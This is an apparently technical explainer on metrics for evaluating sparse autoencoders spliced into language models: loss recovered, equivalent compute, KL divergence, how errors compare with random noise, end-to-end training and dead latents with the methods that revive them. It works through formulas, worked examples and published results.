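| Loss recovered | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Equivalent compute | 46% | 3.3% |

Loss recovered is slightly higher for the strong model, even though splicing in the SAE undoes the gains from a far larger share of its training compute. Near the loss floor, the curve of loss against compute is almost flat, so reducing loss by the same number of nats takes more compute. As models improve, an SAE must therefore add less loss to preserve the same fraction of compute.

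Nanda's concern about precision applies most strongly in this flat region. Nobody can observe the floor directly, and lowering it from 1.7 to 1.6 nats, with the same exponent and original loss, would double the estimate of the strong model's equivalent compute to 6.7%.

Equivalent compute is best understood as a way to express added loss in units whose size people can judge. It doesn't measure the share of the model that the SAE explains, because GPT-4 with an SAE spliced in and a smaller model with the same average loss may fail on entirely different text. The measure remains rare because few researchers have a suitable family of models and a reliable curve.

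### Added loss and the loss ratio

The simplest alternative is to report the added loss, *L*_spliced − *L*_original, in nats. It needs no ablation, and its units are the same at every site in a model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that this may make it more informative than loss recovered, and they switched to it in their later paper on JumpReLU SAEs. For scale, 0.3 nats is roughly the difference in loss on their shared training text between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which has almost seven times as many parameters.

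Researchers can also use added loss to check how well squared error predicts damage. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, added loss followed a clean power law in the normalised squared error. But the relationship depended on the activation function, and at equal squared error TopK SAEs added less loss than the others they tested. Squared error can therefore stand in for added loss when comparing different sizes of one design, but not when comparing designs.

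Another variant divides the added loss by the original loss:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{original}}} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{original}}}$$

In the first example this gives 2 − 3.5/3.3, or 93.9%. The formula is equivalent to loss recovered with a hypothetical baseline whose loss is twice the original, here 6.6 nats. It needs only two forward passes and avoids dividing by a tiny number at sites where ablation barely raises the loss. When an SAE reconstructs the residual stream badly, the result is much lower than the usual score. An SAE that raises the loss by 76%, as one did in Obi Ohagwu's experiment on Pythia-410M, scores 24%.

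However, doubling the loss is an arbitrary baseline. Part of the original loss comes from text that is inherently unpredictable, so the same SAE can score differently on fiction and on computer code even if it adds the same number of nats to the loss on each. Comparing a score of 94% from this formula with one of 98% from the standard formula doesn't show which SAE is better.

### KL divergence

Unlike cross-entropy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole predicted distribution, not just the probability of the token that comes next. If *p* is the original model's distribution and *q* the spliced model's, then

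$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where the sum runs over every token *y* in the vocabulary. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Average KL divergence and added loss are different quantities, though people sometimes treat them as the same. Both average the logarithm ln *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), but with different weights. KL divergence weights each possible token by the original model's probability, while added loss uses only the tokens that occur in the text. The two agree on average only if the original model's probabilities match the text's true frequencies.

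Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and splicing in the SAE changes these to 60% and 40%. The loss falls by 0.18 nats when the first token comes next and rises by 0.22 nats when the second does. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats, and so is the average added loss if each token comes next half the time. But if the first token comes next 60% of the time, the change improves the model's predictions and lowers the loss by 0.02 nats on average, while the KL divergence stays the same.

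KL divergence is a better test than added loss of whether an SAE preserves what the model does, including its mistakes, but added loss is better for checking whether the model still predicts text well. Logging both takes little extra effort because the code already has the model's predictions with and without the SAE.

Researchers often turn KL divergence into a score as well. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, define it as

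$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{spliced}\,\|\,\text{original})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{ablated}\,\|\,\text{original})}$$

with zero ablation in the denominator. This score has the same baseline problem as loss recovered. Jin and colleagues describe it as lying between 0 and 1, but it falls below 0 if splicing changes the predictions more than ablation does. Their formula also puts the original distribution second, which weights each token by the spliced or ablated model's probability. The reverse order generally gives a different number, so a reported KL score should state which order the code uses.

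Their results show why the KL score is useful alongside loss recovered. Jin and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using between 60 and 120 active latents. Loss recovered was at or above 100% for every method except Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input. But with 100 active latents, four methods had average KL scores between 0.960 and 0.963 over five training runs. These SAEs still caused about 4% as much divergence as ablation does, so they had changed the model's predictions even though this did not show up in the average loss.

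### One ratio or an average of ratios

Loss recovered, like explained variance, can be averaged in two ways. The code can sum each of the three losses over all the text and compute one ratio, or compute a ratio for each item, such as a passage or batch, and average the ratios.

AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score metric* gives the formula for an average of ratios in its documentation, but its code adds up the losses and computes one ratio. Both methods give 66.7% on the worked example because its three items are identical, each with an original loss of 2, a spliced loss of 3 and a zero-ablation loss of 5.

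Two unequal items are enough to separate them:

| Item | Original loss | Spliced loss | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | −400% |
| Total | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 51.6% |

The average of the two ratios is −167%, while the single ratio is 51.6%. As with explained variance, one item with a tiny denominator dominates the average, so the single ratio that AI Safety Foundation's code computes is safer. Anyone who reimplements the metric from the printed formula would get the less stable average.

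The difference should be small for the residual stream when each item contains thousands of tokens, because zero ablation then adds many nats to nearly every item. At MLP and attention sites, ablation may add only a few hundredths of a nat, so an average of ratios can be almost meaningless.

### How scores above 100% arise

A score exceeds 100% when the spliced loss is lower than the original loss and ablation still raises the loss. Such a score does not mean that the SAE has improved the model in general.

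Rajamanoharan and colleagues encountered this at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B. They found that their SAE training data differed from Gemma's own training data. On their text, replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss. The layer's attention output was apparently making predictions worse on unfamiliar text, and an SAE that reproduced it imperfectly removed some of the harm.

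Mean ablation would not have been a better baseline in that case. Suppose the original loss is 3.00 and mean ablation lowers it to 2.95, so the denominator is −0.05. An SAE with a spliced loss of 2.98 then scores 60%, while one with a spliced loss of 3.05 scores 200%, even though it does more damage. Code should check that the ablated loss is clearly above the original loss before it reports a ratio, and otherwise report only the added loss.

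Random variation can have a similar effect when the denominator is small. At layer 28 of Pythia-2.8B, zeroing the attention output raised the loss by only 0.006 nats. If a small text sample causes an error of 0.003 nats in the measured difference between the spliced and original losses, the score shifts by about 50 percentage points.

Rounding can also hide a small increase in loss. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running language models, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. Code that stores average losses in this format may report exactly 100% loss recovered for an SAE that adds 0.005 nats to the loss. Storing the averages in a 32-bit format avoids this.

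### The baseline in current tools

Zero ablation remains common despite the objections. Karvonen and colleagues use it to define loss recovered in SAEBench. Their formula reverses the signs of both the numerator and the denominator, which gives the same result. Jin and colleagues evaluated their SAEs with SAEBench's code and give the same definition. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. This helps explain why the zero baseline persists, since a new paper that used a different baseline would be harder to compare with existing results.

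Reproducing a metric requires knowing its evaluation settings as well as its name. One dataset of evaluation results on Hugging Face stores separate settings for whether to compute KL divergence and cross-entropy loss. It also records the text dataset, the context size, the number of batches and the language model's number format. All of these can affect the score, as can the choice of which tokens to include.

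The most useful numbers to publish alongside a score are the two losses that define its scale, *L*_original and *L*_ablated. Readers can then calculate the added loss by multiplying the unrecovered share by the difference between the two losses.

One way to check which baseline a piece of code uses is to replace the SAE with a function that always returns zeros. If loss recovered is then 0%, the baseline is zero ablation. If loss recovered is instead 0% with a function that always returns the mean activation, the baseline is mean ablation. This test works only if the code applies the replacement and the ablation at the same token positions.

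## What a high loss-recovered score leaves out

Loss recovered is an average over ordinary text, so an SAE can destroy a rare behaviour with almost no effect on the score. Suppose a chat model's choice between refusing and answering a dangerous request depends on its prediction at a single token, and such tokens make up one in 10,000 of the evaluation text. The original model gives the right token a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11 nats. With the SAE spliced in, the probability falls to 0.01% and the loss rises to 9.21 nats. The behaviour is gone, but the average loss rises by only 9.1 / 10,000, or 0.0009 nats. If the SAE already added 0.2 nats to an original loss of 3.3, and zero ablation gives a loss of 12, loss recovered falls from 97.70% to 97.69%.

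Sampling noise would hide even that change. If the effect of splicing varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.003 nats, more than three times the effect. A separate average over a hundred of the critical tokens would reveal the damage, but someone has to know which tokens to collect. *Breaking the Block*, a 2025 paper on SAEs for chat models, does this for one known class by reporting KL divergence on special tokens, such as the markers that structure a conversation, separately from the overall figure.

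A feature that appears on one token in ten thousand also contributes little to the squared error, so training gives an SAE little reason to preserve it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an example from image models. Very few of the bird photographs in one dataset showed purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept had them. The paper attributes this to the SAE seeing too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

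### Errors compared with random noise

The damage from splicing depends on the direction of the SAE's errors as well as their size. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation:

$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert_2\, u$$

Here *u* is a random unit vector. Both points have the same squared error, so any difference in the model's output comes from the direction of the error.

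Gurnee used Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream and 16,000 passages of 128 tokens. Depending on the layer, the SAE's version raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, and loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

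Shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to make reconstructions too short, doesn't seem to explain the damage. When Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction, KL divergence was almost zero. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original length made the damage slightly worse. The damage also doesn't seem to come only from errors building up over a passage, which could happen because an SAE can make similar errors at neighbouring tokens. Replacing a single token's activation still caused more than twice as much KL divergence at that token as the random point did.

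Individual tokens varied widely around these averages. Gurnee drew 500 random points for each of several tokens and found that many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random point, while many others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap between the reconstruction and the random points at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but the gap did not correlate with token frequency.

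Gurnee suspected that the random baseline might be unfair, and some readers agreed. A random error vector spreads its length evenly over all dimensions, including any that barely affect the model's output. In Gurnee's hypothetical example, 500 of 1,000 dimensions have no effect on the output, so on average half of the random error's squared length has no effect either. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to squared length, so an SAE error of the same length confined to the other 500 dimensions would increase KL divergence about twice as much. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require about 78% of the dimensions to have no effect.

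A commenter on the post thought the result might favour SAEs. If later layers filter out small disturbances, a random error that slightly changes many features will have little effect, while an error concentrated on a few true features won't be filtered out. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then always be among the most harmful points at their distance from the original activation, but how harmful they were varied between tokens.

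*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced the gap and tried better baselines. An earlier baseline had moved each activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original activation and does extra damage. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other real activations, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. They also tried differences between random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. With either baseline, the KL divergence was generally close to the SAE's, though the match varied considerably between layers.

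In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) summarise the follow-up work as showing that Gurnee's effect disappears. Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious because they could not explain the differences between layers, though their results suggest that SAE errors are about as harmful as other errors with the structure of real activations. Gurnee's practical warning still holds, since such errors do more damage than white noise of the same size.

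*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions mostly behave like real activations. The experiment moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the output changed fastest. On average, this happened at about step 41 when the target was a real activation or a reconstruction of one, and at step 52 when the target was random. The change came slightly but systematically later for reconstructions than for real activations. The paper attributes this delay to lost information.

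### Would a wider SAE remove the error?

If the error consists of features that the SAE had no room for, adding latents should reduce it. Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error might be of this kind by predicting it from the original activation with a linear map:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear part}} + \text{non-linear part}$$

They fitted *B* and *c* by least squares to 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95%. The figure for the error itself is an average over the vector's entries, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that it doesn't show that most of every individual error is predictable.

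Shrinkage doesn't explain the linear part either. If the map had only learned to lengthen reconstructions that were too short, its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as *x*, but their cosine similarity with *x* was about 0.5.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained variance of an SAE with *W* latents as

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

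The non-linear part stayed near 12.2% of the variance at every width. The fit gives these values:

| Latents | Total unexplained | Linear part | Non-linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

The last row depends on the trend continuing far beyond the SAEs that were measured. In other layers, the non-linear part shrank somewhat as width grew, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. It also shrank as L0 rose, so allowing more latents to be active may reduce it where adding latents doesn't.

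The non-linear part of the error also contributes to the loss increase. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the remaining increase disappeared. Each part contributed roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps contributing slightly more. If this proportionality holds and the non-linear part's share stays constant as SAEs widen, widening an SAE will never remove all of the loss increase.

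The linear and non-linear parts also seem to differ in kind. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the non-linear part and 54% when trained on the linear part. Automated explanations of their latents were about five percentage points less accurate for the non-linear part. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear part contains many features not yet learned, while the SAE itself creates most of the non-linear part through errors in which latents it activates and how strongly. In a synthetic test, their estimate of the error the SAE creates correlated at 0.90 with noise they added to the SAE's output. But it also correlated at 0.14 with noise in the input, so some of the non-linear part may come from the activations.

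A better encoder may do little to fix these errors. Keeping the decoder and using a search algorithm to choose the active latents reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the non-linear part. Wider SAEs also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones, so extra width won't necessarily recover a behaviour that depends on one of those tokens.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and compared them with Google's general-purpose SAEs. The clinical SAEs had a smaller reconstruction error, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error includes learnable features, and that the general-purpose SAEs had used their capacity for other features.

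For a given behaviour, the size of an SAE's error matters less than whether the behaviour depends on it. Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of components behind a behaviour, often keep each SAE's error as a separate component called an error node. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the residual-stream error nodes from the circuit completely destroyed the model's performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar result by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which removing error nodes at attention and MLP sites did less harm. Circuits can involve SAEs at many layers, so errors may accumulate in ways that splicing in one SAE would not show. A reader of the agreement study asked whether the linear or the non-linear part of the error restored the behaviour. If only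 the non-linear part did, the error nodes might simply be cancelling the SAE's own mistakes.

### When the score becomes the training objective

If squared error doesn't capture what matters for the language model's output, the SAE can be trained on that output directly. End-to-end training replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the frozen model, and adjusts the SAE to reduce the KL divergence from the original predictions. A sparsity penalty still limits the number of active latents. The loss-recovered score then improves largely because training optimises a closely related quantity.

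Braun and colleagues introduced this method for SAEs on GPT-2 small in 2024. They also tried a version that adds the squared error at every later layer, to keep the model's internal computation close to the original. At layer 6, SAEs with similar L0 gave these results:

| Training objective | L0 | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the SAE's layer | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| KL divergence | 39.7 | 0.099 |
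| KL divergence and error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 |

One objection to training a sparse autoencoder directly to preserve the network's performance comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One reply is that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

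The paper's own results weaken this defence. Its SAEs trained on KL divergence alone reproduced later activations much worse than standard SAEs that added a similar amount of loss, which suggests that they reached the right predictions through different computations in the later layers. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Many sets of latents can evidently achieve the same score, so the score can't be used to identify which set, if any, the model uses. Adding the reconstruction error at later layers to the training loss largely fixed both problems.

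This second version did not make the latents harder to interpret. On samples of about 200 latents per SAE, its automated interpretability scores did not differ from those of standard SAEs with similar L0. Among SAEs with similar added loss, its latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6 but not at layer 10. Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end latents to have more influence on the model's output, but they did not. With L0 near 30, moving an activation along the latents trained on KL divergence alone changed the output least. Lee and Heimersheim note that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more performance with the same number of active latents.

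Later tests on Gemma 2 2B were less favourable to end-to-end SAEs. Karvonen compared fully end-to-end SAEs with SAEs trained on squared error and then briefly fine-tuned on both objectives. The two kinds had similar losses when spliced into the model, but the end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on several SAEBench tests. One test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering its language. Another looks for feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role. The end-to-end SAEs may have done worse partly because their training can't shuffle tokens from different documents. Karvonen also says they could be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret with current tests.

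The brief fine-tuning lowered the added loss but had mixed effects on interpretability. ReLU SAEs got better at isolating labelled concepts and on RAVEL, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and showed roughly the opposite pattern on RAVEL and the classifier test. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the loss on held-out text was almost the same as with both objectives, but squared error was much worse.

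Some SAEs are still trained only on the model's output. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains two as baselines, one to preserve the model's predictions at the tokens where the SAE replaces activations, and the other to preserve predictions at the tokens that follow. Each objective covers only one of these sets of tokens, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

An SAE can even lower the model's loss while reproducing the model's behaviour less faithfully than another SAE does. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE whose reconstructions give a lower loss than the original model, so its loss-recovered score is above 100%. With 64 active latents, however, its normalised squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and its KL divergence (on the paper's scale) was 495, compared with 109. *ScopeSAE* attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation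 that don't help predict the next token, which shifts probability towards the correct token.

It is debatable how closely an SAE should match the original model's predictions. A reader of Gurnee's post argued that changes in the probabilities of incorrect tokens might be noise that doesn't need explaining, except perhaps when the model is confidently wrong. Gurnee replied that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens the original model gave low probability, and that a good random baseline could help determine how much of the remaining difference is noise.

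## Dead latents: windows, thresholds and revival methods

The dead fraction measures how much of an SAE is unused. L0, explained variance and loss recovered don't measure this, because they depend only on the latents that fire. A latent is dead if it has not fired on any token within a chosen window, and alive otherwise. The definition includes a window because nobody can check a latent against all possible text.

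Training code can track dead latents with one counter per latent, as the OpenMOSS trainer does. After each batch, the code resets the counter to zero for every latent that fired and adds the number of tokens in the batch to all the others. With 4,096 tokens per batch and a window of ten million tokens, a latent counts as dead after about 2,440 batches without firing. Until then, the dead fraction is zero even if some latents have never fired.

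Code can also keep a running estimate of each latent's activation density and compare it with a threshold:

$$\hat{p}_i \leftarrow \beta\,\hat{p}_i + (1-\beta)\,r_i$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the current batch on which latent *i* fired. This method has no fixed window, so how long a latent must stay silent before it counts as dead depends on how often it fired before. Suppose β is 0.999, the threshold is 10⁻⁸ and a batch has 4,096 tokens. One firing raises the estimate by 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the latent above the threshold for about 13 million tokens. A latent that used to fire on one token in a thousand must stay silent for about 47 million tokens before it counts as dead.

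### How the window determines the result

If a latent has density *p* and the tokens are independent, the probability that it stays silent over *N* tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on average once in 10,000 tokens has a 44% chance of looking dead in an evaluation of 8,192 tokens. One that fires once in a million has a 37% chance of looking dead over a million tokens, but only a 0.005% chance over ten million. If a latent stays silent over *N* tokens, its density is probably below 3/*N*, because a latent at that density would have had a 95% chance of firing at least once.

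Tokens in real text are not independent, so a latent for DNA sequences may fire many times in one document and then not for a long time. If a latent with a density of one in a million fires in bursts of ten tokens, a burst starts on average once every ten million tokens. The chance that the latent looks dead over ten million tokens is then about 37%, compared with 0.005% if its firings were independent.

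Published windows for calling a latent dead differ by a factor of about 50. For its 2023 SAEs, Anthropic used a window of 12,500 training steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 102 million tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, used two million tokens in January 2024 and ten million in April 2024. Gao and colleagues also used ten million. Chaudhry and colleagues used 10,000 steps, which they describe as ten to fifty million tokens, but the batch size they list for Pythia-70M gives 82 million. The last column shows how often a latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens would look dead.

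| Source | Window in tokens | Chance of looking dead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 102 million | 0.004% |
| Anthropic, January 2024 | 2 million | 82% |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 10 million | 37% |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 37% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 82 million | 0.03% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 41 million | 1.7% |

The SAELens training guide does not give the window or threshold behind its dead-latent curve, so anyone who quotes the curve should look them up in the configuration. Interpreting a window measured in steps also requires the batch size, because 10,000 steps cover 32 times as many tokens at a batch size of 8,192 as at 256.

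### Why latents die

A latent receives a gradient only from tokens on which it fires. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so an inactive latent's encoder weights receive no gradient. Its decoder direction receives none either, because the activation that multiplies it is zero. The same is true in a TopK SAE for any latent outside the top *k*. If training leaves a latent inactive on every token, the ordinary loss provides no gradient to reactivate it.

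An L1 penalty makes latents likely to die early in training. Let *e* be the current reconstruction error, *d*ᵢ the latent's unit-length decoder direction, and λ the penalty coefficient. Raising the latent's activation by a small amount δ lowers the squared error by about 2δ *e*·*d*ᵢ and raises the penalty by λδ, so training favours a larger activation only if 2*e*·*d*ᵢ is greater than λ. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the error typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 and is negative half the time, so training lowers the activations of most new latents on most tokens. Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates* attributes dead latents to the L1 penalty, which it says kills them before they learn a useful direction.

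In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, the number of dead latents seemed to depend on the optimiser and to rise with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more repetitive data.

### Similar directions as a cause

Chaudhry and colleagues call the problem feature starvation and argue that its root cause is similarity between decoder directions. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which puts them 8 degrees apart. An input along the first direction should activate only the first latent, and likewise for the second. The encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, so it needs very large weights to switch between the latents over such a small angle. On their account, training instead pushes the encoder outputs of some of these latents below zero, and they stop activating.

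One experiment used synthetic data with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. All the SAE designs worked reasonably well when the directions were independent, but 97.7% of latents died in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 16 when the directions shared a strong common component. Sparsity and noise stayed the same, so this is good evidence that similarity between directions can kill latents, at least in a TopK SAE with no revival method.

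Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN), adds a penalty on squared activations and gives each latent its own L1 weight, which depends on its recent activity. They compared it with TopK at similar L0 values:

| Data | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar directions | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
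| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

AEN usually had fewer dead latents, but it explained less variance on both language models, and far less on Llama. The TopK baseline had no auxiliary loss or resampling, so the comparison doesn't show that AEN beats TopK as people normally train it. Chaudhry and colleagues left interpretability tests to future work.

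It isn't clear why AEN keeps more latents alive. The paper's formula gives rarely active latents the larger L1 weight, which should make them more likely to die. Yet the paper attributes the improvement on Pythia to stronger penalties on highly active latents. The squared penalty may explain part of the effect. An activation of 4 on one latent adds 16 units to the penalty, while activations of 2 on each of two identical latents add only 8, so the penalty favors splitting activation among similar latents. On Pythia at an L0 near 32, the 90th percentile of similarity between decoder directions was 0.63 for AEN and 0.33 for TopK, which fits this explanation. On Llama, however, AEN's directions were less similar than TopK's.

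### Resampling

Resampling gives dead latents a new start. In 2023, Anthropic did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of one million steps:

1. The code finds every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. It computes the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and draws one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the squared loss. An input with a loss of 3 is therefore nine times as likely to come up as one with a loss of 1.
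3. It scales the chosen input to length one and makes it the latent's new decoder direction.
4. It points the encoder in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length for live latents, and sets the bias to zero. The latent then fires only weakly at first and on similar inputs.
5. It clears the optimiser's stored statistics for the changed weights.

Resampling lowers the dead fraction in sudden steps and can cause loss spikes. If the code resets the counters, a resampled latent can't count as dead again until a full window has passed, even if it never fires. The dead fraction is then low right after resampling, whether or not the new directions are useful. In the 2023 schedule, latents that died after step 100,000 stayed dead unless ordinary training revived them.

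### Ghost gradients

Ghost gradients, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, give dead latents a training signal at every step. The method runs the SAE a second time using only the dead latents, and replaces their ReLU with an exponential, whose value and slope are always positive. It scales their combined output to half the length of the ordinary reconstruction error, then computes the squared difference between the scaled output and that error. It rescales this difference to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss. Because the scaled output is too small to match the error, the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' encoder outputs until some of them fire again.

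Anthropic reported very few dead latents with this method, often none, and results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the SAE's training compute, but it could still be worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large SAEs could die even with resampling.

The benefit of ghost gradients depended on the rest of the training setup. A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them had received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. Anthropic's March *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that after bug fixes and other changes, several earlier interventions no longer helped meaningfully. In April, Anthropic saw no improvement in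 loss from either ghost gradients or resampling.

### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues use a simpler version called AuxK. The code takes the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce a reconstruction *ê* of the SAE's error *e*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Gao and colleagues add the AuxK loss with a weight of about 1/32. It can reuse the encoder's forward pass, so it raises compute by only about 10%. They also start each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests with neither measure, compared with only 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE, which used both.

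Ghost gradients and AuxK aim to lower the dead fraction by training latents that have not fired within a set window to fire again. A single firing resets a latent's counter. If the logged metric uses the same window as the auxiliary loss, a low dead fraction mainly shows that the loss is reviving latents. Gao and colleagues use a window of ten million tokens and describe 10⁻⁷, or one firing per window, as in some sense the minimum density. Some latents near that density may be alive only because the auxiliary loss keeps reviving them.

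### Preventing deaths from the start

The setup in Anthropic's April 2024 update prevents most latent deaths without any revival method. It initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raises the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end. SAELens also recommends raising the L1 penalty gradually, and its sample run does so over the first 5% of training.

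Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2025) adds a penalty on latents that don't fire, which gives them a gradient on every token where they are inactive. The coefficient has to be very small, 3 × 10⁻⁶, because almost every latent is inactive on almost every token. The recipe also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training. In an SAE with a million latents, each then fires on about 1% of inputs, so all of them can learn before the sparsity penalty grows.

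### Width and training length

Wider SAEs tend to have a larger dead fraction. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Their own SAE had less than half as many latents, but about 15 million were alive. The number of live latents is therefore worth reporting alongside the dead fraction.

Wider SAEs appear to have more dead latents partly because the window is fixed. Average density is L0 divided by the number of latents, so at the same L0, a wider SAE has a lower average density. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density roughly follows a bell curve. Suppose one standard deviation on that curve is a factor of ten in density, L0 is 100 and the window is ten million tokens. An SAE with 1.6 million latents would then appear to have 4.5% dead latents, and one with 16 million would appear to have 22%, even if every latent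 in both would eventually fire.

Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that limited sampling may also explain why so many AEN latents never fired on Llama. But in an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 128, the average latent should fire on about one token in a thousand, or nearly 1,000 times in a million tokens. Limited sampling can explain a dead fraction of 39% only if the latents' densities are extremely unequal.

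Longer training can raise or lower the fraction of dead latents. In Anthropic's 2023 SAEs, more of the rarest latents died as training went on. In Gao and colleagues' tests with AuxK, encoder and decoder directions matched at initialization, or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. Very short runs can leave most latents unused, as in Obi Ohagwu's SAEs for Pythia. The dead fraction over the whole run is therefore more informative than its final value.

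### Latents that are alive but useless

Anthropic's 2023 SAEs had a large group of latents with densities around 10⁻⁷, and almost none of these latents looked interpretable. Such a latent fires about ten times on average in the 102-million-token resampling window, so it almost never counts as dead and is rarely resampled.

These latents seem to be failures of training. Neel Nanda found that their encoder directions were nearly identical, even across random seeds, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic traced the shared direction to neurons that are weakly active on all text. Subtracting the decoder bias from the SAE's input gave these neurons a nearly constant value, so weights on them worked like an extra negative bias. Whenever training pushed a latent to fire less, it strengthened those weights. If longer training silences such latents, the dead fraction rises even though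 the SAE has lost nothing useful.

If a revival method makes a latent fire occasionally on noise, the dead fraction falls but the SAE gains no useful latent. Near-duplicate latents also count as alive, and Anthropic noted that its 2023 setup often produced many of them in wide SAEs.

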